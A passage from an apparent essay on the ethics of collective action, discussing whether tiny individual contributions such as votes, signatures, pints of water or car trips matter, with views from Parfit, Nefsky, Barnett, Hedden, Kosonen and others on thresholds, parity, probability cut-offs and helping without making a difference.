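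The philosopher Larry Temkin objects that comparisons aren't always transitive. If "larger" meant "heavier or taller", Ann could be larger than Bill because she is heavier, and Bill larger than Carl because he is taller, but Ann would not be larger than Carl if he were both heavier and taller than her. Hedden replies that "larger" doesn't mean this, and that standard linguistic theories treat all such comparisons as transitive. He admits that the dispute is hard to settle.

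Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that three theories of vagueness all imply a threshold in every case of collective harm. The first holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. The second counts a vague claim as true if it is true wherever one could reasonably draw the line. Every way of drawing the line puts a threshold somewhere, so on this view there is a threshold, although no particular switch is definitely the one. The third lets borderline claims be neither true nor false.

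But Gunnemyr adds that the threshold may be imperceptible, in which case crossing it does no morally relevant harm if only perceptible differences matter. Hedden's best answer is the example of an animal that feels pain but can't make judgements about its own experiences. It could never tell any two of its pains apart, yet agony would still be worse for it than a mild ache. If so, a difference in pain can matter even when the sufferer can't detect it.

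### Barnett's staircase

Barnett avoids the sorites series by asking what would follow if tiny contributions never mattered. In a variant of Parfit's case about sharing water among thirsty people, he assumes that one drop more or less can't change how much anyone suffers.

Barnett imagines 10,000 equally thirsty travellers, one on each step of a staircase. There is one drop of water on the bottom step, two on the next, and so on up to 10,000 drops, or a pint, at the top. The traveller at the bottom proposes moving to the top while everyone else moves down a step. She would gain 9,999 drops and the others would lose one each. If losing a drop makes nobody's suffering worse, the move would reduce total suffering. But there would still be one traveller on every step, and the travellers are all alike, so the total can't have changed. Barnett concludes that a single drop can make a difference.

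Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, strengthen the argument with only three people. They assume for simplicity that one drop makes no difference but two drops do.

| Arrangement | Alice | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 drops | 2 drops | 1 drop |
| B | 2 drops | 1 drop | 3 drops |
| C | 1 drop | 3 drops | 2 drops |

From A to B, Carla gains two drops and the others lose one each, so B contains less suffering than A. By the same reasoning, C contains less than B, and A contains less than C. These comparisons form a cycle, which is impossible if "less suffering than" is transitive.

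Carlson and colleagues also show that thresholds can't be far apart. If 100 drops relieve someone's thirst even slightly, at least one of those drops must make a difference when added to the ones before it. This matters for the standard reply, because if there were only one threshold in the whole pint, people might know they were far from it.

A critic could reply that a group can suffer more even if none of its members does, just as a committee can become more confused when one member becomes more confident of an eccentric view. Carlson and colleagues answer with an example in which Dee and Ed have 500 drops each and neither notices a change of fewer than 100. If Dee gets 100 more and Ed loses 99, there is less suffering, because only Dee notices. If Ed then gets 100 and Dee loses 99, there is less suffering again. Each now has 501 drops, so someone who thinks single drops make no difference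 would have to say that one extra drop each reduced the pair's suffering.

Even if tiny benefits are real, a person who isn't a utilitarian might think it more important to give one traveller a whole pint than to give 10,000 travellers a drop each. Barnett points out that the staircase makes this view awkward too. The view implies that moving the bottom traveller to the top is the better choice, although the choice only affects who stands where. He suggests that its defenders could borrow the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's principle that very weak claims to help don't count against much stronger ones.

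### When neither outcome is better

Hedden's repair shows that neighbouring outcomes can't all be equally good, but this doesn't guarantee that any of them is worse than the one before. Two outcomes can be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. For example, a job in philosophy may be neither better nor worse than one in journalism. If they were equally good, an extra $100 would make the philosophy job better, but for many people the $100 wouldn't settle the choice.

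Parity arises when several things matter and there is no exact way to weigh them against each other. It doesn't arise in the original torture machine case, where only the intensity of the pain changes, but Hedden thinks it may arise in the case of climate change. A little more warming makes some people less comfortable and others more comfortable, and affects which people are born.

Hedden changes the torture machine so that each switch makes the pain slightly more intense but also alternates it between burning and throbbing. A slightly stronger burning pain is on a par with a slightly weaker throbbing one. No switch makes the outcome worse than it was before, yet the victim ends up far worse off than at the beginning, so this collective harm has no threshold.

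Expected value needs a number for each outcome, and parity leaves gaps in the ranking. Hedden uses a rule called *Prospectism*, which considers every consistent way of filling those gaps. An act is wrong if, however one fills them, some alternative has a higher expected value. Suppose there are n torturers, and one of them thinks that every number of others from 0 to n − 1 is equally likely to flip their switches. Let v(k) be the value of the outcome when k people flip. Then

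expected value of refraining − expected value of flipping = (1/n) × [v(0) − v(n)]

The values of the outcomes in between cancel, as in the telescoping sum. However the gaps are filled, v(0) stays above v(n), because being in no pain is definitely better than being in agony. Flipping is therefore wrong, even though it is certain not to make the outcome worse.

If the torturer knows that exactly 16 others will flip, the two possible outcomes are on a par, and Prospectism permits flipping. But a little uncertainty can change this. If it is equally likely that 16 or 17 others will flip, the difference between not flipping and flipping is half of v(16) − v(18). The pain is of the same kind with 16 switches on as with 18, but it is worse with 18, so flipping is wrong. For other forecasts, the answer depends on the probabilities and on how much parity there is.

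Prospectism is controversial. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield holds that nobody is required to choose one option over another if they are certain that neither will bring about greater value. Hedden compares the two views in his footnotes, using a choice between two sealed boxes. Two prizes that are on a par have been placed in the boxes, one in each, by a coin toss, and a $5 note lies on top of the left box. Prospectism requires taking the left box, since it offers the same chances plus $5. Schoenfield's principle doesn't, because adding $5 to either prize doesn't make it better than the other. Hedden doesn't try to settle the dispute, so his defence of consequentialism in cases of parity is conditional on Prospectism.

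Infinite groups are a different kind of exception, because there is a threshold but no one person can change whether it is reached. In Hedden's example, each person chooses whether to flip a switch, and the switches determine whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. In a related puzzle called Satan's Apple, each of infinitely many people has a slice of apple that is pleasant to eat, and everybody goes to hell if infinitely many eat theirs. Whatever the others do, each person does slightly better by eating, so under consequentialism they should all eat.

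### What matters when somebody counts

The sorites dispute hardly affects elections and petitions, because their rules set an exact threshold. We can therefore know that a signature could be pivotal without having a theory of pain.

The meter example is relevant where people influence a decision indirectly. A constituent's letter may not noticeably change an MP's mood, and there may be no exact number of letters at which the MP feels under pressure. But the MP eventually votes for the bill or doesn't, and something unrelated that happened that morning may affect the vote. The letter can still slightly raise the chance of a vote for the bill, and the expected difference depends on the size of that increase.

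Parity can matter even when the count is exact. Suppose one candidate would do more for schools and the other more for hospitals, and their victories would be on a par. Prospectism can't help here as it did with the torture machine, where having no switches on was clearly better than having all of them on. Neither victory is better, so even a vote that was certain to decide the election would give the voter no reason to prefer one candidate.

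## Is a tiny chance of a large effect a good reason to act?

Suppose one candidate's victory would clearly be better, and a voter knows that she has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the election. If deciding it would be worth £10 billion to the public, her vote has an expected value of £100. Someone could accept this calculation and still doubt that she has a reason to spend an hour voting, since she will almost certainly change nothing. Barnett, who defends voting for the sake of its results, admits that it sometimes feels pointless to him too.

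One argument for going by expected value is that it works best in the long run, because the average payoff over many bets is very likely to be close to the expected payoff of each (Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*). But a person who votes in 100 elections like this one has only a 1 in a million chance of ever being pivotal, so her average payoff will almost certainly be zero rather than the expected £100.

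Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that, over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. When the chances are as small as a voter's, the series has to be so long that it must include other people's decisions too. Hayden Wilkinson, whom Kosonen quotes, points out that how the world goes depends on countless small decisions by different people. If they all maximize expected value, even very unlikely benefits will eventually occur, provided that the chances are independent enough.

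### Ignoring chances below a cut-off

Some philosophers think people should simply ignore very small chances. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues for treating them as zero, however much is at stake. The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Its supporters have drawn the line in very different places, as Kosonen reports:

| Proposed by | Cut-off | Reason |
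|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | About the chance of getting 50 or 51 tails in a row |

Buffon's and Condorcet's cut-offs would rule out nearly every vote in a large national election, and Buffon's would also rule out the life jackets in Norcross's example. Monton's would rule out very few votes. Gelman and colleagues estimated a 1 in 500 billion chance for a voter in the District of Columbia, and even that is 4,000 times as large as Monton's cut-off.

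Parfit objected to ignoring chances below a cut-off, and Barnett quotes his example about nuclear reactors. In the example, engineers ignore any chance of one in a million or less, and each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. Suppose there are 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each. Together they run this risk a million times in ten days. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63% after ten days and 95% after thirty.

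Parfit concluded that when the stakes are very high, nobody should ignore any chance, however small. His example supports only a weaker conclusion. The engineers go wrong by applying the cut-off to one component on one day. They would avoid the disaster if they applied it to the chance that at least one component in any of the reactors will fail over many years.

### One act or many

Defenders of cut-offs make a similar argument. Monton and another philosopher, Smith, say that a person should judge relevantly similar choices together, and should not ignore a small chance if the total chance across those choices is above the cut-off. Pruss (2022) suggests applying the cut-off to policies instead of single decisions. Otherwise, someone who is regularly offered the same small chance of an enormous benefit might turn it down every time, and almost certainly miss out.

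This helps when one person makes all the choices, but often different people make them. In Kosonen's example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence stations stops it. Suppose there are 10 million stations, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, and firing has a small cost. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99.99%. But if each operator ignores chances below 1 in 100,000, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

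The operators could avoid this by asking whether all of them together have a good chance of success. But then an operator with the only station on Earth should not fire, while an operator with one station among 10 million should. This is backwards, because the lone station has a one-in-a-million chance of saving the Earth, while a station firing alongside 9,999,999 others has only about a 1 in 22 billion chance of being the one that saves it.

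Even a large group's chance of making a difference may fall below the cut-off. Kosonen considers a donor whose $10,000 gift to AI safety would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. On the same cautious estimates, $1 billion from many donors would reduce it by 1 in 100,000. That chance of making a difference is above Condorcet's cut-off but below Buffon's, so on Buffon's view the donors should ignore it even as a group.

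Ignoring small differences can also make a person's preferences go round in a circle. Kosonen illustrates this with a cut-off of 2%, which is far too high to be realistic but keeps the numbers simple. A donor has three options:

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Lives saved now |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 2 |
| B | 4% | 1 |
| C | 3% | 0 |

The donor ignores a difference of one percentage point, so A beats B by saving one more life, and B beats C in the same way. But A and C differ by two points, which is enough to count, so C beats A. Whichever option the donor picks, another is better.

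### Pascal's mugging

A cut-off is attractive mainly because it deals with a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. In the version that Russell (2022) retells in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger says he has magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal is almost certain that this is a lie. But if he thinks there is any chance that the stranger is telling the truth, the stranger can raise the offer until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

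Philosophers use *fanaticism* for the view that Pascal should pay. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines it as the view that for any guaranteed outcome, however good, and any chance, however small, there is a prize so large that the chance of winning it is better than the guaranteed outcome.

A cut-off stops the mugger only if Pascal's estimate falls below it. Kosonen objects that with Monton's cut-off of 1 in 2 quadrillion, a chance just above it could still outweigh any certain benefit if the prize were big enough, while a chance just below it would count for nothing. Another solution is to cap how valuable an outcome can be. But then saving some very large number of people for certain could be better than almost certainly saving a larger number, however large.

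A 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an election differs from the mugger's offer in two ways. The stakes depend on how many people the result affects and how much it affects them, so nobody can raise them at will to make up for a smaller chance, as the mugger can by promising more. The chances also add up across voters. If a million people who would have stayed at home vote for the same candidate, and each has a 1 in 100 million chance of being pivotal, together they have about a 1% chance of changing the result. If a million people pay the mugger, their combined chance is hardly better than one person's, because it all depends on whether he has magical powers.

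Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is usually too coarse to settle the probabilities of very improbable outcomes, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round them down to zero. This is a good reason to ignore the mugger, but not to ignore a vote in a close race, where polls and past margins give a reasonable estimate of the chance that one vote decides the result. The argument is stronger for very safe seats, where the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of vote margins.

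People already take precautions against chances of about this size. Ord estimates a 1 in a million chance that an asteroid or comet will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, or about 1 in 100 million a year. The chance that a year of searching the skies prevents such a catastrophe must be smaller still, yet governments pay for the search. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it difficult to reject mainstream projects for protecting the long-term future without also rejecting seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But Kokotajlo thinks it would be naive to put preventing extinction above everything else if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

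### Wanting to make a difference oneself

Anyone who uses a cut-off also has to decide what counts as a single possibility. Suppose 130 million people vote, and the forecast of a candidate's share is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Then no exact vote total has more than about a 1 in 6.5 million chance of occurring. A person who applied Condorcet's cut-off to each total would ignore every possible result, including comfortable wins.

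Kosonen describes a version called *Tail Discounting* that avoids this problem. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the unlikely extremes at either end, so dividing the outcomes more finely doesn't change the result. But it doesn't allow a voter to ignore her chance of being pivotal. In a close race, her candidate might easily win or lose, so neither result is an unlikely extreme, and Tail Discounting still counts the 1 in 100 million that her vote adds to the chance of the better result.

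To ignore her vote, she would have to apply the cut-off to her own chance of making a difference. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, make the same point about Evie, a donor with $1,000 to give. Evie could support work to prevent human extinction, with perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of making the difference, or a health charity that is much more likely to do a modest amount of good. The chance of extinction need not be tiny even though Evie's chance of preventing it is.

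Many people who prefer the health charity say they are being cautious. Greaves and colleagues reply that this kind of caution concerns how much good the donor does, not how well the world goes. Someone cautious about how well the world goes might be especially keen to prevent a disaster.

In one example, Rio and Renzo each choose between two projects. The safe one saves two lives but does a small harm, say a tenth as bad as a death. The risky one does no harm and has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, so its expected value is slightly higher. Each might still choose the safe project to be sure of saving someone. But the risky projects are linked so that if both are chosen, exactly one will succeed. Together, Rio and Renzo would then be certain to save four lives, as many as with the safe projects, without the harm.

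A threshold can produce the same result. Suppose 10,000 people each have an hour to give. Each can do a certain £50 of good at a food bank, or join a campaign that will do £1 million of good if enough people join. They know only that the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10,000. However many others join, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being pivotal, so joining has an expected value of £100. If they all join, the campaign is certain to succeed and they do £1 million of good, compared with £500,000 if they all choose the food bank.

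A preference for making a difference can go wrong even when only one person is choosing. In another case from Greaves and colleagues, with the numbers filled in, a coin toss and the person's choice together determine how many people survive:

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 21 |

Option A always saves ten people. Option B saves nobody if a coin lands heads and 21 people if it lands tails. Ten other people survive anyway if the coin lands heads, but none do if it lands tails. A therefore gives equal chances of 10 and 20 survivors, while B gives equal chances of 10 and 21. Anyone who cares only about how many people survive should choose B, although a person who wants to be sure of making a difference may choose A.

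Greaves and colleagues suggest that people may want to make a difference because it makes their own lives more meaningful, a different motive from wanting the world to be better. They don't say that this motive is immoral. A volunteer may reasonably find the food bank more satisfying than the campaign, but that isn't evidence that the campaign does less good.

### Doubt about which result is better

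A voter's reason can also disappear because she may be backing the wrong side. Let p be her chance of being pivotal and q the chance that she has picked the better result. Suppose a pivotal vote gains V if she is right and loses V if she is wrong. Then

expected difference = p × [qV − (1 − q)V] = pV × (2q − 1)

A voter who is 55% likely to be right keeps only 10% of the value that her vote would have if she were certain. For example, a vote for Jason Brennan's $33 billion candidate was worth about $135 when the chance of being pivotal was one divided by the number of voters. Allowing for doubt changes this as follows:

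| Chance of being right | Expected value of the vote |
|---|---|
| 100% | $135 |
| 75% | $67.50 |
| 55% | $13.50 |
| 51% | $2.70 |
| 45% | −$13.50 |

If voting takes time she values at $20, she needs to be more than about 57% likely to be right. The required probability is lower if a right vote would do much more good than a wrong one would do harm. The same calculation applies to any contribution that might backfire, such as AI safety research that also speeds up dangerous AI.

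Lomasky and Geoffrey Brennan argued in 2000 that voters usually shouldn't be confident about which result would be better. Nefsky cited them as sceptics about tiny chances, but the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) objects that their argument doesn't depend on the size of the chance, since it would apply almost as well to a vote that was certain to decide the election. The post adds that people defending the claim that votes make no difference often switch to this argument without noticing.

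Barnett lists Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman among the writers who argue against voting on the grounds that voters know too little. He replies that whether voting is rational given what voters believe is a separate question from whether it is rational given what they ought to believe. Someone who foolishly thinks a candidate is the messiah has an excellent reason to vote, given that belief, but this doesn't show whether the vote is a good idea. Barnett's defence of voting is meant for a well-informed citizen, so it could succeed even if most voters are badly informed.

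Doubt can also be a reason to find out more. If a few hours of reading would raise the voter's chance of being right from 51% to 60%, her vote would be worth $27 instead of $2.70. Whether the reading is worth her time depends on how reliably it improves her judgement, which is a question about political knowledge rather than thresholds.

### Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green

Nefsky objects that expected value can give the wrong verdict even when it is clear which result is better. In Nefsky's example, Ms. Lavish has an indoor swimming pool, travels constantly and drives her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning and usually walks, cycles or takes public transport, but once in a while she drives an old car to the woods to go hiking. Nefsky stipulates that one of Green's drives produces the same emissions and pleasure as one of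 Lavish's, and that their alternatives are equally good.

If the expected harm of such a drive is smaller than the benefit, both drives are permissible by expected value, and Lavish may be doing nothing wrong. If the expected harm is larger, both drives are wrong by expected value, including Green's rare trip. Nefsky finds both conclusions implausible. She raises the same problem for theories on which a drive is wrong because it is participation in a harmful system, since both women participate.

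A defender of expected value could say that Lavish deserves much more criticism because she does wrong much more often. Nefsky answers that Green doesn't seem to be doing anything wrong. Nor can the defender assume that Green enjoys her drive more because it is rare. Lavish may enjoy her weekly ritual more because it is familiar, and Green may have good hikes close to home. Letting people give extra weight to their own pleasures leaves the same difficulty if each drive is judged separately, because the two drives are alike.

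Nefsky therefore suggests that people have an *imperfect obligation*, here a duty to keep their emissions low enough over time. Lavish breaks it by driving and flying so much, even if no particular Sunday drive is wrong. Green can drive to the woods without breaking it.

Someone who accepts the standard reply can agree with much of this by distinguishing a reason to act from an obligation. Nefsky allows that Green may have some reason not to drive. The expected harm could be that reason, while a limit on how much a person can be morally required to do over time determines when ignoring such reasons is wrong. Suppose each drive does $1 of expected harm and gives the driver 60 cents' worth of extra pleasure. If Lavish takes 300 such drives a year and Green takes three, Lavish does $300 of expected harm and Green does $3. Green has also given up many comforts to keep her emissions down, while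 Lavish has given up almost nothing.

A consequentialist who thinks it is always wrong to choose an act with a lower expected value can't accept this compromise. On that view, Green should stay at home, since her drive does 40 cents more harm than good. Nefsky also points out that, on the usual form of consequentialism, Lavish's whole pattern of driving can't be wrong unless at least some of the individual drives are wrong. But a person can give up the strict rule about expected value and still think that a small chance of preventing a great harm is a reason to act.

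## Can a person help without making a difference?

In a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, ten thousand men lie in the desert, intensely thirsty. Ten thousand other people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart. The cart will go out to the men, who will share the water equally. If everybody pours, each man gets a pint. But one person's pint gives each man only a ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, and one drop more or less doesn't seem to change how thirsty anyone feels.

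The standard reply handles this case easily if each drop relieves a man's thirst a little, because a shared pint can then do as much good as a pint given to one man. Barnett's staircase supports the view that each drop does relieve thirst a little. Nefsky rejects that view, and if she is right that a drop can make no difference at all, the expected difference of pouring is zero. She and several other philosophers have looked for a reason to pour that would hold even then.

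### Helping while the outcome is open

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, suspects that people who plan to vote for Hillary Clinton think of their votes as doing something towards a Clinton victory, without imagining that Clinton might win by one vote. If someone points out that a single vote won't change the result, they may start talking about civic duty instead, but Nefsky thinks their first thought was right.

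She developed this idea in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), and Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, quotes her conditions. Suppose that an act could be part of what causes an outcome. It could help to bring the outcome about if and only if, at the time of acting:

1. It is possible that the outcome will occur.
2. It is possible that the outcome will fail to occur.
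3. It is possible that the outcome will fail to occur at least partly because there are not enough acts of this type.

Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, finds a further condition in one of Nefsky's footnotes, which is that it must be possible that the outcome will occur at least partly because there are enough such acts. In the desert case, the men may stay thirsty because too few people pour, so each pint could help. If enough people pour, each pint will have helped, although none made a difference.

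An act can be among the causes of an outcome without helping. In Nefsky's example, a driver sees that a parking meter has enough money in it to last until six. She adds more, although she knows that parking is free after six. The police see a time later than six on the meter and don't give her a ticket. Her coins are part of the reason, but they are superfluous because she was never at risk of a ticket for an expired meter.

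Contributions are also superfluous once a threshold has been passed. Phelan's petition gained 4,048 signatures after the 10,000th. On Nefsky's account, these later signatures could not help bring about the government's response, while the first 10,000 could and did. The order of signing therefore matters for helping, although it doesn't matter for being pivotal. No pint can help if a perfectly reliable machine will top up the cart after everyone has had a chance to pour, because the outcome is certain before anyone reaches the threshold.

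In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks describes a threshold that people are certain to miss. Three hikers, Aiko, Bartoli and Caleb, meet a fourth who is dangerously dehydrated. She will survive only if all three give her their remaining water, and Aiko refuses. If nothing can change his mind, Bartoli and Caleb can't help by giving her theirs, because Nefsky's first condition fails. If Aiko might listen, the fourth hiker could still survive, and Hindriks thinks the other two may have a duty to persuade him.

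The standard reply and Nefsky's account have the same implications in all these cases, since a contribution can't be pivotal when the result is certain. They differ when the result is open. Nye and colleagues point out that on Nefsky's account, a voter with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an even presidential race has a 50% chance of helping the better candidate win.

A 50% chance of helping sounds like a much better reason to vote, but it isn't clear how strong a reason it is. Nefsky suggests that the reason is stronger when the outcome matters more, when the contribution is larger, and when the chance of success is closer to 50%. The last condition is awkward because the chance of helping keeps rising as the chance of success goes above 50%. If there is a 99% chance that enough people will pour, each pint has a 99% chance of being part of what relieves the men, but the chance of helping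 drops to zero when success is certain. Nefsky avoids this sudden drop by letting the reason weaken as success becomes more certain, but then its strength no longer matches the chance of helping.

Asker argues that reasons to help can be as weak as the reasons in the standard reply that Nefsky finds inadequate. New laws or cheaper substitutes may do far more to close factory farms than customers who stop buying meat, and too few customers may stop in time. One customer then has a small chance of making a small contribution, so a slight inconvenience could outweigh their reason to stop.

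### If the other contributors were machines

Fanciullo tests Nefsky's account by replacing the other people with machinery. In one version, a single mechanism will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. Adding another pint seems pointless, yet Nefsky's conditions for helping seem to hold, because the men may stay thirsty for lack of water. Nefsky could answer that a mechanism doesn't act, so the men would not be thirsty for lack of *acts* of pouring.

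But this answer has odd results. It implies that a pint can't help if the other 9,999 pints would come from separate mechanisms, each of which may or may not release one. But it also implies that a pint could help if the other pints would come from 9,999 selfish people who might slip on a wet floor and accidentally throw their water into the cart, since spilling water is still something a person does. Fanciullo thinks we should judge the two cases similarly.

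If there is a threshold, the standard reply can distinguish the important cases by your chance of being pivotal, regardless of who or what is acting. Suppose the men need at least 5,000 pints to feel any better. With the single mechanism, the total without your pint is either 0 or 9,999, so you have no chance of being pivotal. With 9,999 independent mechanisms that each have a 50% chance of releasing a pint, your chance is about 1 in 125. It is the same with 9,999 people who each have a 50% chance of slipping.

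### Taking part

Another view is that people should pour because it makes them part of the group that relieves the men's thirst. The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people take part in a joint project by intentionally doing their part in it, so each of them can say "we did it".

Nefsky raises two objections to views of this kind. If doing your part means helping, the view presupposes that the pint is useful, which the person holding the pint doubts. If it means showing concern for the men, you could do that just as well by keeping the water and holding up a supportive banner. The question is why people should do the kind of thing that relieves thirst when enough of them do it.

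Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren proposed a version in 2020 that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. You take part by adding to the *underlying dimension*, the quantity that brings about the result once enough people have added to it. In the desert, this is the water in the cart. A pint adds to the water whether or not it does any good, so this view doesn't presuppose that pouring is useful.

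Nefsky replies with a case about a vending machine. Three walkers, A, B and C, find two starving hikers near a machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. A has a $5 bill, B has a $10 bill and C has a quarter. Together, A and B can buy three bars. C's quarter would raise the total to $15.25, which still buys three. By adding to the money in the machine, C would count as taking part, but that seems to be no reason at all to put the quarter in. Similarly, a woman who wades into a rising canal to rescue a man raises the water very slightly, but this doesn't make her one of the people trying to drown him.

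One reply is that the underlying dimension should be food, to which the quarter adds nothing. Nefsky answers that this would make the view useless for climate change, where the view has to count people as taking part when they emit greenhouse gases, even if they don't measurably change the temperature.

The quarter is useless only because C knows the other amounts. If C had no idea how much was already in the machine, the quarter would have a 1 in 16 chance of buying another bar, so C would get a quarter's worth of food in expectation, as with the chickens at Kagan's butcher.

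The other charge also applies to Wieland and van Oeveren's view. On their view, someone who pours in one drop and keeps the rest of the pint takes part as fully as someone who pours it all, because even a drop adds to the water in the cart. Asker raises the same point against Nefsky. If the relevant type of act is "adding water", a drop meets her conditions as well as a pint does. If each amount is a separate type, we need to say which amounts are large enough, and there may be no principled way to do so.

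Nefsky can answer that larger contributions give stronger reasons, and Asker accepts that this largely solves the problem. But Nye and colleagues' variation shows that this answer doesn't work for the vending machine. One, two or three quarters from C would buy nothing, while four would buy a fourth bar. C's reason to contribute depends on whether the money makes a difference, rather than growing steadily with the amount.

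In a later paper, Wieland holds that the reason to take part is stronger when the group is more likely to succeed. Nefsky objects that the reason would then be strongest when the machine is certain to fill the cart anyway. But she grants that people may have a reason not to be involved in a harm that will happen whatever they do, and she feels this about the last of the harmless torturers. Participation views may explain that reason better than they explain why anyone should pour.

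### Being one of the causes

Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, defends the weaker claim that people can contribute to a wrong without making a difference to it. In Katz's example, Carla is thinking of buying a dress from a large retailer whose suppliers use child slaves. The retailer would stop selling the dresses if fewer than 10,000 people a year bought them, but a million do. Katz accepts that one more sale would change nothing, but argues that Carla would still be one of the causes of the wrong.

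The argument uses a test from legal theory, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Suppose a measure needs three votes, and A, B, C and D all vote for it. Nobody's vote is pivotal. But A, B and C were enough to pass it, and B and C alone would not have been, so A's vote was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other three. (Katz applies the test to all four votes together, but that set would be sufficient even without A.)

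In the vending machine case, this test gives a better answer than Wieland and van Oeveren's view. Whichever part of the walkers' money we select, the quarter is never needed to reach the price of another bar, so it isn't a cause of the hikers' getting food.

Katz also imagines 10,000 strangers who each throw a rock at a man at the same moment, though ten rocks would have been enough to kill him. It is hard to deny that each of them helped to kill him and acted wrongly. But Katz concedes that Carla's contribution is tiny, and that the size of a market's harm doesn't by itself show why she should avoid contributing to it. Katz doesn't conclude that such purchases are usually wrong, all things considered.

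Whether your help would be a cause of a good outcome is a poor guide to choosing where to help. In an example from Nye and colleagues, two people have been poisoned. One needs a single dart of antidote to survive, and the other needs two. Two rescuers have just fired one dart each, one at each person, and you have the last dart. By Katz's test, your dart will be a cause of survival for whichever person you hit, but only the person who needs two darts still needs yours.

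### Acting as evidence of what others will do

The standard reply counts only what an act would bring about. This is how *causal decision theory* evaluates choices. Its rival, *evidential decision theory*, also counts what an act indicates about things it doesn't affect, including other people's choices. For an outcome worth V,

evidential value = V × [P(success if I contribute) − P(success if I don't)]

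where each probability is how likely success would seem to someone who knew only which choice I had made, along with the rest of my evidence.

*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* illustrates the difference with a case about two people who can't communicate. Each can take $1,000 or leave it, and leaving it gives the other person $1 million. Whatever the other person does, taking the money makes you $1,000 richer, so causal decision theory recommends taking it if you care only about money. But if the two of you think alike, leaving the money is evidence that the other person will leave it too. Evidential decision theory recommends leaving it if the chance that you both make the same choice is above 50.05%.

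*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* gives the example of a voter in New Jersey, where a 2020 forecast gave Joe Biden more than a 99% chance of winning. Her vote has almost no chance of deciding the election, but it may be evidence that similar people in swing states will vote too. Suppose the better candidate's victory is worth £10 billion, and the evidence from her voting raises the probability of that victory by 0.01 percentage points. The evidential value of her vote is then £1 million, even if the vote itself changes nothing.

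This could also explain why many people feel more reason to pour alongside 9,999 others like themselves than alongside 9,999 machines. Their own choice is evidence of what those people will do, but not of what the machines will do.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. Members of the same demographic group tend to vote alike, but the voter already knows which group she belongs to and has seen the polls. The effect depends on how much her decision adds to that evidence, which the paper doesn't estimate. Whatever motivates her may also bring out her opponents. The theory also has the strange implication that somebody who has always voted for the loser might have to vote for the worse candidate. Defenders of causal decision theory have a more basic objection, which is that the New Jersey voter won't cause anybody in a swing state to stay at home by staying at home herself.

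### Choosing where to help

Nye and colleagues describe a worker who could help organize a union on either of two shifts. The day shift needs three organizers. Three other people will come forward if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50% chance, and otherwise none will. Joining this shift would make no difference, because the worker would be either the fourth organizer when three are enough or the only one. The night shift needs four organizers, and the worker has a 50% chance of persuading three others to join. Joining that shift raises the chance of success from zero to 50%.

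Expected value clearly favours the night shift. Nefsky's conditions for helping hold on both shifts, and each has a 50% chance of success if the worker joins. If anything, her account favours the day shift, where one organizer is a third of the number needed, compared with a quarter on the night shift.

The same problem arises for voters in safe states. If helping means being one of a set of votes that was enough to win, a voter whose party is sure to carry her state has a good chance of helping to elect its presidential candidate. A supporter in a state the party is sure to lose has almost no chance of helping, even though both voters may be equally unlikely to decide the election.

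Hindriks's view differs from expected value reasoning when the odds are long. It says people are obliged to contribute only if their act raises the chance of success by enough and the overall chance is high enough. How much is enough depends on the stakes and the costs, so people may have to keep searching for a lost child when they could give up on a lost teddy bear. If two acts have the same cost and stakes, raising the chance of success from 0 to 1% makes the same expected difference as raising it from 50% to 51%, but Hindriks's view may require only the second.

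Nye and colleagues suggest that Nefsky could keep the idea of helping but measure how much a contribution helps by its chance of making a difference. A voter could still say she has a 50% chance of helping the better candidate win, which may motivate her more than a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. But if she used this measure to choose between campaigns, she would make the same choice as if she used expected value.

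## Do joint projects and social movements have a critical mass?

In the union example, each shift needed a stated number of organizers. People who organize real strikes and protests rarely know such a number, but they often hope to reach a critical mass, the point beyond which a movement or joint project sustains itself or succeeds. Near that point, one person could make a large difference by bringing in others.

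### A hundred people in a square

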